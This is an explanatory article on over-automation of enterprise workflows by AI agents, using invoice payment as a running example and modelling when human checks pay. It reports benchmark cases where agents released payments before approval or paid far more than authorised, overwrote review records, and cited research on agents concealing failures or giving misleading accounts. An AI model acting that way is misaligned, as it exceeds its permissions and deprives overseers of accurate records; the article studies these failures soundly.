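# Over-automation in enterprise AI: how handing workflows to agents creates new failures, and what is known of their frequency and cost

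## What over-automation means and how agent-run work can fail

Over-automation means giving a system a larger share of a task, or fewer human checks, than is worthwhile after accounting for failures, repairs and supervision. Researchers in aviation and industrial control have worried about it for more than forty years. The concern now extends to ordinary offices because organisations are handing AI agents operational work such as changing software, answering customers and processing records.

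An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as databases, email or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which writes an answer and stops, an agent runs in a loop, which the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes as observing, planning, calling tools, updating a memory and verifying the outcome. A *workflow* here is a sequence of steps by which an organisation gets a recurring piece of work done, whether people or software carry them out. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a workflow as a program that fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model picks the next step. A *checkpoint* is a point in a workflow where a person must look at the work before it continues.

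### Paying a supplier, by hand and by agent

When a supplier invoice arrives, a clerk types the supplier, the amount and the bank account into the accounting system. She matches the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record to confirm, for example, that the company ordered forty chairs, received forty and was billed for forty. A manager with authority over the budget approves it, and someone else in the finance department releases the payment. Approval and release are checkpoints. The clerk is also a check, because she has dealt with this supplier for years and knows that it never changes its bank account, but no chart of the process shows this.

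Software vendors and researchers already divide this work among agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents that extract data from PDF invoices, validate them against purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates and execute payments. Suppose a company adopts a similar system in which the agent reads, matches and pays invoices, and the manager now approves only those above $10,000.

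Handing a clerk's work to an agent does not automatically transfer what the clerk knew. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build agents, includes an invoice-screening task in which the model is not given the rule for stopping an invoice and sees no examples of several kinds of fault. The model has to learn the rule by asking the customer, much as a new clerk would.

### How the agent-run version fails

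A *cascading error* is one that later steps treat as correct and build on, so that one fault causes several. Suppose the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names. It matches the invoice to an open order from the wrong supplier for about the right amount, pays, and marks that order as settled. When the wrong supplier's own invoice for that order arrives a week later, the agent rejects it as a duplicate. Each later step was reasonable given the false record. *Per-step reliability*, the chance that a single step is done correctly, therefore matters more in longer chains.

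An agent can finish a month's invoices before anyone looks at one, and it may make the same mistake every time the same conditions come up. A clerk can also confuse two suppliers, but her mistakes are scattered, she processes only a few dozen invoices in a morning, and other people handle them after her. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four current models through 1,600 attempts at tasks in two simulated banks. One task was to divide $40,000 among partners. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and xAI's Grok 4.7 in seven of eight. All fifteen failures produced the same wrong payments, with one recipient getting $165 too much and the other two getting $96.25 and $68.75 too little. The total was right every time, so a control that compares the total paid with the total owed would have passed all fifteen. Because the two models came from different companies,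 the result also suggests that having a second model check the first may not catch such errors.

A checkpoint is lost when an action that a person used to have to review goes through without review. The company may have removed the check on purpose, as with the $10,000 limit above, or the agent may bypass a check that is still formally in place. This second case is where an agent differs most from a clerk, who knows that signing as the manager is fraud. An agent can in practice do whatever its access rights permit. If its account can release payments, an instruction to wait for approval does not prevent it from releasing them without it. In nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for this, agents executed the action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they acted before approval or for an amount other than the approved one. In five of eight attempts at a separate task, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers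 everything outstanding, $21,320 more than the instalments it was authorised to pay.

A human checkpoint can also be in place but ineffective. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), this can happen when the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no authority to stop it.

The harm from losing a checkpoint depends on which actions it controlled. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, such as deleting data that has no backup. A payment to the wrong account can sometimes be recovered. A *harmful side effect* is a damaging action that the agent was not instructed to take, such as emailing the wrong person. Approval limits based on invoice value don't prevent this kind of damage.

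Some losses can't be traced to a cause. *Failure attribution*, which means finding which step, component or person caused a failure, was easier when an invoice carried the initials of someone who could be asked about it. When an agent handles the invoice, the fault might lie in the scan, the model, the instructions, an outdated rule in a database, or with the manager who set the limit. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for asking that person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of why they acted, or concealed failures. Agents may also destroy evidence during ordinary work. In the supplier task just mentioned, all four models overwrote an earlier review note and lost part of the record of that review, in 31 of 32 attempts.

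Good logs help in finding the cause of a failure, but only up to a point. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) built an automatic tracer and tested it on 60 synthetic failures whose causes they had planted. It found the right step in 72.7% of them. The causes of real failures aren't known in advance, so nobody can score the tracer on them in this way.

### Older research on automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of the human side of this problem in control rooms and cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes them worse at both duties. Skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one", yet has to take over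 when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to judge those decisions.

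In the invoice example, the clerk who used to match two hundred invoices a day now gets only the six that the agent could not match. Those six are probably the hardest, and she no longer sees the other 194, which taught her what a normal invoice looks like. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A company in its first year with agents may depend on the same kind of skills, which is a reason not to extrapolate from a good first year.

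Bainbridge herself points to a limit of the analogy when she says that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Office work gives a company chances to pause that a pilot in mid-air never has, such as holding an invoice for a few days, but only if someone designs the workflow to allow it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It causes errors of omission, as when a manager misses a forged invoice because the agent didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when a manager approves a payment because the agent recommended it, although the delivery record shows the goods never came. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complacency, a related problem,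 appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for most managers who approve invoices.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who monitor a process instead of running it lose track of its state and perform worse when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse, because the user must follow a long, fast stream of actions while answering repeated permission requests, and ends up approving them without reading ("approval fatigue"). They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that following an agent's plan as it runs and authorising its actions is more demanding than judging a page of search results. This seems right, but theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of users' own reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all of its empirical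 evidence on oversight predates agents that could work for long stretches.

Most of this concerns the person at the checkpoint, but in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley put some of the blame on designers and managers. Besides *misuse* (relying on automation too much) and *disuse* (neglecting it), they described *automation abuse*, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Over-automation is closely related, but it is judged by whether the whole arrangement was worthwhile, so an arrangement that harms the operator's skills may still not count as over-automation.

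In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) restates his theory of how a system's structure can lead to accidents, which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a *system accident*, which he calls a "normal accident", everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected, and the failure cascades because the parts are tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety resource, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain time once it starts. Perrow's remedy is to divide the system into modules, with barriers that keep a failure in one part from spreading to the next.

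Bank-World provides a small, mild example of such an interaction. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, the agents deducted fees from the sum they credited to a customer, then charged the fees again. Either step alone would have been fine. A company that pays approved invoices every Friday has a barrier, possibly without knowing it, and an agent that pays invoices on arrival removes it. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima from his category because, he writes, managers there did not play safe. Similarly, a company that lets an agent release payments with no approval step has made an ordinary management mistake rather than suffered an unforeseeable interaction.

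### When a failure counts as over-automation

Clerks pay duplicate invoices too. A failure shows over-automation only if the process did worse than the alternative would have done. For work of the same value, the comparison is between total costs per invoice:

$$C = W + V + F$$

Here $W$ is the cost of doing the work, $V$ is the *verification cost* (the time and money spent checking whether the work is right), and $F$ is the expected cost of failures, including repairs. Savings appear as a lower $W$, and the cost of human error is the $F$ of the old process.

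A company can over-automate even when the agent costs less than the all-human process it replaced, because another option may cost less still. In an invented example, clerks and managers process an invoice for $9, including $1 for errors. An agent working alone costs $5, with $1 for running it and $4 for errors. Having a manager approve the agent's work adds $2 for checking but cuts the cost of errors to $1, for a total of $4. A company that uses the agent alone has over-automated, because it dropped a $2 check that would have prevented $3 in errors. A fixed program with no agent may cost even less.

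In the economic model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), each further degree of checking takes more effort than the last, because glaring errors are easy to find while the rest require recomputation, outside records or an expert. The model rightly compares delegation with what the worker achieved without AI, but it assumes that work done without AI needs no checking. Accounts departments had approvers long before they had agents, so a fair comparison would count the approvers' time as part of the human work.

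It is also hard to tell from an agent's accuracy how much human checking it needs, and a company pays for both the agent and the checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agent systems audit patient records in 750 cases, with a rule for which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76% for agent and clinicians together, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

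A failed project differs from a failure in operation, which happens after an agent has taken over real work. If a company spends a year on an invoice agent that never matches invoices well enough to go live, it loses the budget, but its clerks keep paying suppliers throughout. The company hasn't over-automated, because it never handed over the workflow. Figures for abandoned AI projects are therefore weak evidence about over-automation, and a company may even have cancelled a pilot because its tests correctly showed that the agent wasn't ready.

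### Exposure and very large losses

*Exposure* is the number of tasks, runs or hours of agent work in which a failure could have occurred. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the exposure. For example, 40 wrong payments would be a failure rate of 10% in 400 invoices but only 0.01% in 400,000.

The 41 approval failures in Bank-World are 16% of the 255 attempts in which an agent executed an action that needed approval. Dividing by all 800 attempts in that half of the benchmark gives 5%, which is misleading because most of those attempts fall outside the nine audited tasks. The 16% is an average across models, which ranged from no failures in 67 attempts for Grok 4.7 to 17 in 64 for Gemini. It also depends on what counts as a failure, since the 41 include five payments that were $20.47 *below* the approved amount. Judging whether the 16% shows over-automation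 requires comparing it with the rate at which bank staff make the same errors.

Error counts are doubtful outside a simulation. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish the data, because people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

An average failure cost based on a short record can also be badly wrong if a few very large losses make up much of the total (statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed). Suppose an agent handles 100,000 invoices a year and saves $3 on each after ordinary errors, or $300,000. Suppose also that once every twelve years, on average, it makes a $5 million payment that can't be recovered. Those payments cost an average of about $417,000 a year, so the agent loses money overall. But there is about a 65% chance of five years in a row without one,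 and the accounts would then show a steady profit of $3 an invoice. If the bad payment came once every twenty years on average, the agent would be worth having, but its first five years would most likely look the same.

Counting errors one by one misses this. *AppSci-Bench* treats a missed bad invoice as the costly error in this line of work, and gives the share of bad invoices caught as much weight as overall accuracy. But that share counts an $80 invoice the same as an $800,000 one. Chatrath and colleagues' framework allows a separate limit on risk where the severity of failures matters. The limit can cap either the probability of a loss above some size or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases (Conditional Value at Risk). Either would suit the invoice agent better than an average does, but a company would still need to estimate how often the $5 million mistake happens, and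 five clean years are hardly enough evidence for that.

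## How errors build up along an automated chain, and when a human check pays

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an invoice, from reading the PDF to releasing the payment, and does each step correctly with probability $q$. Suppose also that the steps are *independent*, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. Then the probabilities multiply, and a case of $n$ steps is free of error with probability

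$$P(\text{no error}) = q^n$$

If $q = 0.99$, then $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$, so 18.2% of cases contain at least one error. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a year would have errors in about 1,820 of them. If $q = 0.999$, the share falls to 2.0%, or about 198 invoices.

People usually quote this formula as a warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a run with no errors drops below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) instead uses the formula to argue that once steps are fairly reliable, a small improvement makes much longer chains feasible. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the length at which half of runs succeed from about 69 steps to about 693.

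### The break-even condition for a check

Now let a reviewer look at every finished invoice before the money leaves. She costs $2 an invoice and catches 70% of the bad ones (an assumed figure, which only experiments on real reviewers can test). In the cost comparison $C = W + V + F$, her check adds $2 to $V$ and lowers $F$. Write $d$ for the share of bad cases she catches and $L$ for what an uncaught error costs over and above fixing a caught one. The check pays if

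$$d\,(1-q^n)\,L > V$$

With $q = 0.99$ this means $0.7 \times 0.182 \times L > 2$, so the check pays if an uncaught error costs more than about $16. With $q = 0.999$ the error must cost more than about $144. The company spends $20,000 a year on checking either way, but it catches about 1,275 bad invoices when $q = 0.99$ and only 139 when $q = 0.999$.

Better agents therefore make it rational to drop checks. If an uncaught error costs $50, the check saves $6.37 per invoice when each step is 99% accurate, but only $0.69 at 99.9%. At the higher accuracy, the reviewer costs more than she saves, even though she catches the same share of errors. On these numbers, a company is right to remove her, although 198 bad invoices will then go out each year instead of 59.

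Rare, very large losses can reverse that. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad invoices cost $50 each and the remaining one costs $200,000. The average error then costs about $250, and the check saves $3.47 an invoice even at 99.9% per step, so the company should keep it. But at 10,000 invoices a year, the $200,000 error occurs only about once in five years. A short record can easily miss it, like the $5 million payment in the earlier example, and make the check look wasteful.

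It may be cheaper to check only the invoices that could produce the large loss. If those are all among the 500 biggest, checking the 500 costs $1,000 a year and prevents about $28,000 in expected losses, a net saving of about $27,000. Checking all 10,000 costs $20,000 and prevents about $35,000, a net saving of about $15,000. Selective checking requires knowing in advance where the large losses are, and sorting invoices by value misses harmful side effects.

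### How long to check, and when to stop

A reviewer also decides how hard to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn something up. If an error is present, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. An escaped error costs $c$ minutes of someone's time later, and a caught one costs $R$ minutes to repair. The first minute of checking is worthwhile only if the share of bad drafts exceeds

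$$\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

In Lijo's example, $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, $R$ is 10 and $c$ is 600, which gives a break-even error rate of 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the agent's true error rate checks each draft until the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, then stops. As a result, 0.85% of drafts go out wrong whether the agent gets 30% or 2% of them wrong. A better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's search formula, and under other detection curves the share of drafts that go out wrong varies with the agent's error rate. Still, it suggests that better agents may not improve quality by themselves.

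A company still has to establish that the agent's error rate is below break-even. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires checking 352 consecutive drafts of the same kind of work and finding all of them free of errors. The number is roughly three divided by the break-even rate, so higher stakes require more drafts.

In the same example, underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes a task once the extra errors that escape review are counted (this holds when the true error rate is above 8.5%). A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes.

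The $2 cost of a check and the 70% catch rate can also change. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of work, where a minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. The busier she is, the higher the risk of error has to be before she checks a draft. An agent that produces more drafts can therefore reduce checking without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that skimming becomes the rational choice, even for someone who means to be careful, once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. At 99.9% per step, the reviewer sees about 50 good invoices for each bad one. If this leads her to skim and her catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, the break-even loss doubles from $144 to $288, which strengthens the case for removing her.

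### Checking only the end of a chain

A company also has to decide where in the workflow to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares this with setting inspection intervals for railway tracks, where engineers weigh the cost of inspections against the cost of later repairs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model of the choice.

In their model, a person can do a step by hand, which takes a fixed time. Or the step can be *augmented*: the AI attempts it, the person spends time $t$ prompting and checking, and they repeat this until the attempt succeeds. With success rate $q$ that takes $1/q$ attempts on average and costs $t/q$. Finally, the firm can join several consecutive steps into a *chain*, in which the AI does all of them and the person checks only the last output. The steps before the last are then *automated*, because nobody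 looks at them. For a chain of $k$ steps the expected cost is

$$\frac{t_{\text{last}}}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k}$$

A person who checks only the end result makes one check per attempt instead of $k$, but a single failed step spoils the whole attempt. The average number of attempts is therefore one divided by the product of the steps' success rates. For 20 steps at 99% each, this means 1.22 checks per finished case, against about 20 if someone checks every step. At 90% per step, checking only at the end takes 8.2 checks per finished case, and adding a checkpoint halfway reduces this to 5.7. The less reliable the agents are, the more checkpoints are worth adding.

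The model's most surprising result is that a firm may automate a step that people do better. The authors give this example, in units of working time:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand: 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand: 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI: 4.4 |

Choosing the cheapest option for each step separately costs 35.4 in total. Having the AI do all three steps as a chain costs $4 / (0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9)$, or 15.6. The AI is bad at step 2, so using it for that step alone would cost 11.7, about twice what a person costs. But giving step 2 to a person breaks the chain, and then somebody has to do or check step 1 at a cost of at least 25. Rerunning the whole chain until it succeeds is cheaper, even though it fails about three times out of four.

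That conclusion assumes that the final check is perfectly accurate. Checking step 1 directly takes 25 units, yet a 4-unit look at the final output has to reveal any fault that step 1 introduced. This is plausible when a faulty early step visibly breaks the result, as with a program that won't run. It is much less plausible when an agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier's order, because the payment at the end looks normal. If the final check misses 30% of the failed attempts in this example, about 47% of the outputs that the worker accepts are wrong. Her measured working time still falls from 15.6 to 8.3 units because she sends fewer attempts back, so a company that tracked only working time would record this as a success. Demirer and colleagues consider checks that take longer as the chain grows, and their reasoning holds if the extra time is modest, but they still assume that the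 check is perfectly accurate.

Running the chain again also has to be harmless. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) points out that retries can have consequences when an agent's actions change other systems. For example, an agent can't revise a payment it has already sent. Each new attempt needs a fresh chance of success, and an agent that divides the same $40,000 wrongly in eight out of eight attempts doesn't have one.

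The model also implies that firms drop human checks abruptly, even when the AI improves gradually. In a two-step example, the firm at first uses no AI. As the AI's quality rises, the firm gives it the easy step and has a person check the result. At a quality of about 0.92, the firm switches to having the AI do both steps in sequence, and nobody checks the hard step, which the AI still gets wrong more than half the time.

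Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with documented business processes and found that the steps AI performs come in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, AI is also more likely to perform those whose neighbouring steps it performs. This supports the idea that firms chain steps, but the data don't measure whether the checks at the end of those chains catch enough errors.

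### O-ring automation

The multiplication that makes long chains fragile can also raise the value of human work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed step ruins the whole product, and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor as saying that when machines make some links in the chain more reliable, improvements in the remaining human links become worth more.

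Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limit on the worker's time. Output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks she still does. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

Contrary to the pessimistic reading of $q^n$, handing tasks to a less accurate agent can reduce errors overall if it gives a person more time for the remaining tasks. In an invented example, a clerk does four tasks on each invoice, spends two minutes on each and gets each right 98% of the time, so $0.98^4$, or 92.2%, of her invoices are entirely right. An agent then takes over two of the tasks and gets each right 97.5% of the time. The clerk now has four minutes for each of the other two and gets each right 99% of the time. The share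 of entirely correct invoices rises to 93.2%.

The gain disappears if the company uses the freed time to give her twice as many invoices. She is then back to two minutes a task, and only 91.3% come out right. The company may still prefer this because it has halved the labour per invoice, but it has more errors than before. Gans raises a similar possibility in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, where he writes that lawyers with 90% of their work automated might have less to do, with fewer of them needed. The gain also depends on extra time improving the remaining work. That is a fair assumption for negotiating with a supplier, but a poor one for watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong, given what Bainbridge reported about attention.

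When a person does an essential step herself, better agents make her care more valuable, because a mistake of hers now spoils a case that would otherwise have been right. Gans and Goldfarb's optimism applies to this kind of work. But many of the jobs that agents leave to people consist of checking the agents' work, which becomes less valuable as agents improve because there are fewer errors to find. The break-even condition applies to those jobs.

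### Do errors really multiply?

Real invoices differ in difficulty, which is enough to make the formula inaccurate. Suppose the agent fails 20% of the steps on the hardest 5% of invoices and makes no errors on the rest. The average step is still 99% reliable, but only 4.9% of invoices contain an error, instead of 18.2%. Checking every invoice now pays only if an uncaught error costs more than about $58. If the company can recognise the hard invoices beforehand, checking only those pays once an uncaught error costs more than about $3. Whenever cases differ in difficulty, all else being equal, a calculation based on average step reliability understates the share of cases without errors.

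Wan and colleagues at the software company Postman directly tested whether multiplying the success rates of single subtasks predicts how often a chain of them succeeds. They had 19 models carry out simulated tasks in which an agent fetches and changes data in other programs, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. Multiplication predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were almost identical.

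Some of that gap comes from the grading. The benchmark grades only the last subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on, and successful runs needed a median of just 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks. The paper's other explanation is that a model that handles the early part of a task tends to handle the rest. The paper doesn't separate the two effects. The 74.4% also leaves out two of the eleven simulated systems, on which no model completed a 20-subtask chain, and including them lowers it to 60.9%. The result is good evidence against plain multiplication, but it doesn't give a company a corrected formula to use for its invoices.

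Other work is similarly cautious about the formula. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. It describes its evidence as only suggestive. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent errors as a useful null model but argues that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course.

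A split like that changes both sides of the break-even condition. Fewer cases go wrong, which makes checking everything less worthwhile, but each bad case is worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes experiments in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history made its later answers less accurate. This effect doesn't change the chance of a first error, but it raises $L$, the cost of letting that error through.

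### Can the agent catch its own errors?

The formula also counts a case as bad even if the agent notices the mistake and repairs it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their work after reaching a complete solution, and about 93% of the errors these checks reported were real. But many errors went unnoticed, and when an agent did find one, it repaired the solution in only 49% of cases. The best model repaired 76% and the worst 24%.

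The average comes from command-line tasks, which are a different kind of work, so applying it to the invoices is a stretch. If it did hold, an agent that noticed all its bad cases would still leave 9.2% of invoices wrong, down from 18.2%, and the threshold above which a human check pays would rise from $16 to about $31. Self-repair therefore helps, but at 99% accuracy per step it falls far short of eliminating the errors.

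Handing the case to a person would help a lot when an agent finds an error it can't fix. In Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, agents had tools for asking a question or reporting that they were stuck, but used them in only 7 of 219 failed runs. Wan and colleagues find this defensible because the agents could have discovered everything they needed. The agents also hardly ever stopped to ask on the tasks that no model passed.

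### One model checking another

Companies can also have a second model review invoices, which costs far less than $2 each. If a human reviewer misses 30% of errors and a model misses 60%, then 18% get past both, again assuming the misses are independent. If the model catches only errors that the human would have caught anyway, 30% still get through.

The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Because accurate models' errors are more correlated, the problem may not fade as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, and that this held across vendors.

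Adding a review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two reviews in fresh sessions by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. All three pairs of reviews missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

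An AI reviewer can also become less thorough in the way Lijo's model predicts for people. Lijo had an AI model check draft briefs against company filings and told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. Compared with when it was told the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which a wrong figure got through rose from zero to 22.5%.

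AI review can still be worth buying. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a check that costs five cents and catches 40% of bad invoices pays for itself if an uncaught error costs more than about $6. But its low price doesn't make it a replacement for the human check. It will mostly remove the errors that are easy to find, so the person who checks after it will see fewer and harder errors than the 70% catch rate was based on.

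## Why firms may automate more than is good for them or for others

A company can use the break-even condition to work out when a human check pays for itself, but it can still automate too much in two senses. *Private over-automation* is automating beyond the firm's own interest, as when it drops a $2 check that would have saved it $3. *Social over-automation* is automating in a way that benefits the firm but makes others lose more than it gains. If the company saves $2 by dropping a check and its suppliers then spend $3 chasing late payments, the decision will look good in the company's own accounts. Better measurement helps a company avoid private over-automation but gives it no reason to avoid social over-automation.

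### Agent work grows faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In their model,

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{available knowledge}}$$

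$$\text{cost to verify} = \frac{\text{expert's wage} \times \text{feedback delay}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but does not change the cost to verify. The feedback delay, the time until the true outcome is known, ranges from milliseconds for an error in a computer program to years for a venture-capital investment. More experienced checkers are faster, but each check costs more if their wages rise more steeply than their speed.

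Another assumption in the model is that agent work grows in proportion to computing power, while checking capacity is people's hours multiplied by their experience. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each invoice can check 120 in an eight-hour day. That covers 60% of the output of an agent that handles 200 a day, but only 6% if the agent handles 2,000. Catalini and colleagues expect a widening *measurability gap*, which they define as the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify.

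A firm stops checking a task when checking costs more than its "verification budget", the most it will pay for safety. This is private over-automation only if the firm undervalues the check. A firm can easily undervalue it when its records don't yet include a rare large loss, like the earlier $200,000 error, and it then loses money on average by dropping the check. A firm that values the check correctly and still drops it is serving its own interest, and the remaining concern is harm to others. Catalini and colleagues mean this second case when they call unverified deployment "privately rational", so their paper supports the claim about social over-automation at least as much as the one about private over-automation.

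Some of the model's assumptions are too strong for ordinary office work. It counts only verifiable agent work as productive and the rest as risk and waste, but a reliable agent gets most invoices right whether or not anyone checks them. The formula also charges the expert's wage for the whole feedback delay, on the grounds that she is liable until the outcome is known. That may suit a venture capitalist but not an accounts department, where a clerk with the purchase order can find in minutes an error that might otherwise take 60 days to surface.

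Checking also doesn't always have to increase with output. An error-free sample of the size Lijo calculates is enough to show that the agent's error rate is acceptably low, whether the agent then writes a thousand drafts or a million. But a sample can't stop an individual bad payment, and it will probably miss an error that occurs once in 50,000 invoices.

People become good checkers by doing the routine work that agents now take over, so a company that stops hiring junior clerks will later run short of competent reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the *Missing Junior Loop*. The savings are immediate, but the company loses expertise only as experienced people leave. If it will need those reviewers itself, it has automated more than is good for it. The problem is also social, because a trained clerk can leave for a rival, which gives every company a reason to let others do the training.

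The evidence covers only the beginning of that process. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which Catalini and colleagues cite, found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaced work rather than assisting it. The same economists' update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), puts employment of that age group in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. A fall in junior employment fits the argument, but these figures don't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

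### A worker who gains by not checking

A firm can over-automate against its own interest even when nobody in it miscalculates, because the person who decides how carefully to check may bear little of the loss. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. When she delegates, the probability of a good result is

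$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the AI's success rate, $p_w$ is hers and $\phi$ is the share of the AI's errors that she finds. She weighs her own reward for success and penalty for failure against her effort. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the cost of her effort.

In the paper's illustrative case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure costs her 6, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of her effort cost. For a worker who spends 2 units of effort on the task by hand, these values give:

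| Way of working | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegate, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate, find 25% of AI errors | 72% | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Delegate, find 54% of AI errors | 79% | 4.0 | 8.3 |

A worker who can't find AI errors delegates without checking; she gains 0.6 and her employer loses 2.0. A worker whose checks find a quarter of the errors also prefers to delegate, and her employer still loses 0.5. Delegation benefits both worker and employer only when the worker is good at checking.

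This is how reducing the effort of delegation can lower quality. Delegating without a check reduces the worker's expected reward by 1.4 units (14 units at stake, times a 10-point drop in the success rate), so she does it only if it saves her more than 1.4 units of effort. Suppose the task takes 1.6 units of effort by hand and writing instructions for the AI takes 0.5. Delegating then saves only 1.1 units, so she does the task herself. If a better interface makes the instructions effortless, delegating saves 1.6 units, so she delegates and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

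A more accurate AI can have the same effect. Suppose another worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, her expected loss from delegating drops from 1.4 units to 0.7, so she starts to delegate, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. If she wrongly believes that the AI has reached 70% when it is still at 65%, she also delegates, and her success rate falls to 65%. Both cases assume that she checks too poorly for checking to be worth her effort. Slightly better checking skills can also lower the success rate, because a worker may start to benefit from delegating before she checks well enough for her employer to benefit. In this example, the drop is less than one percentage point.

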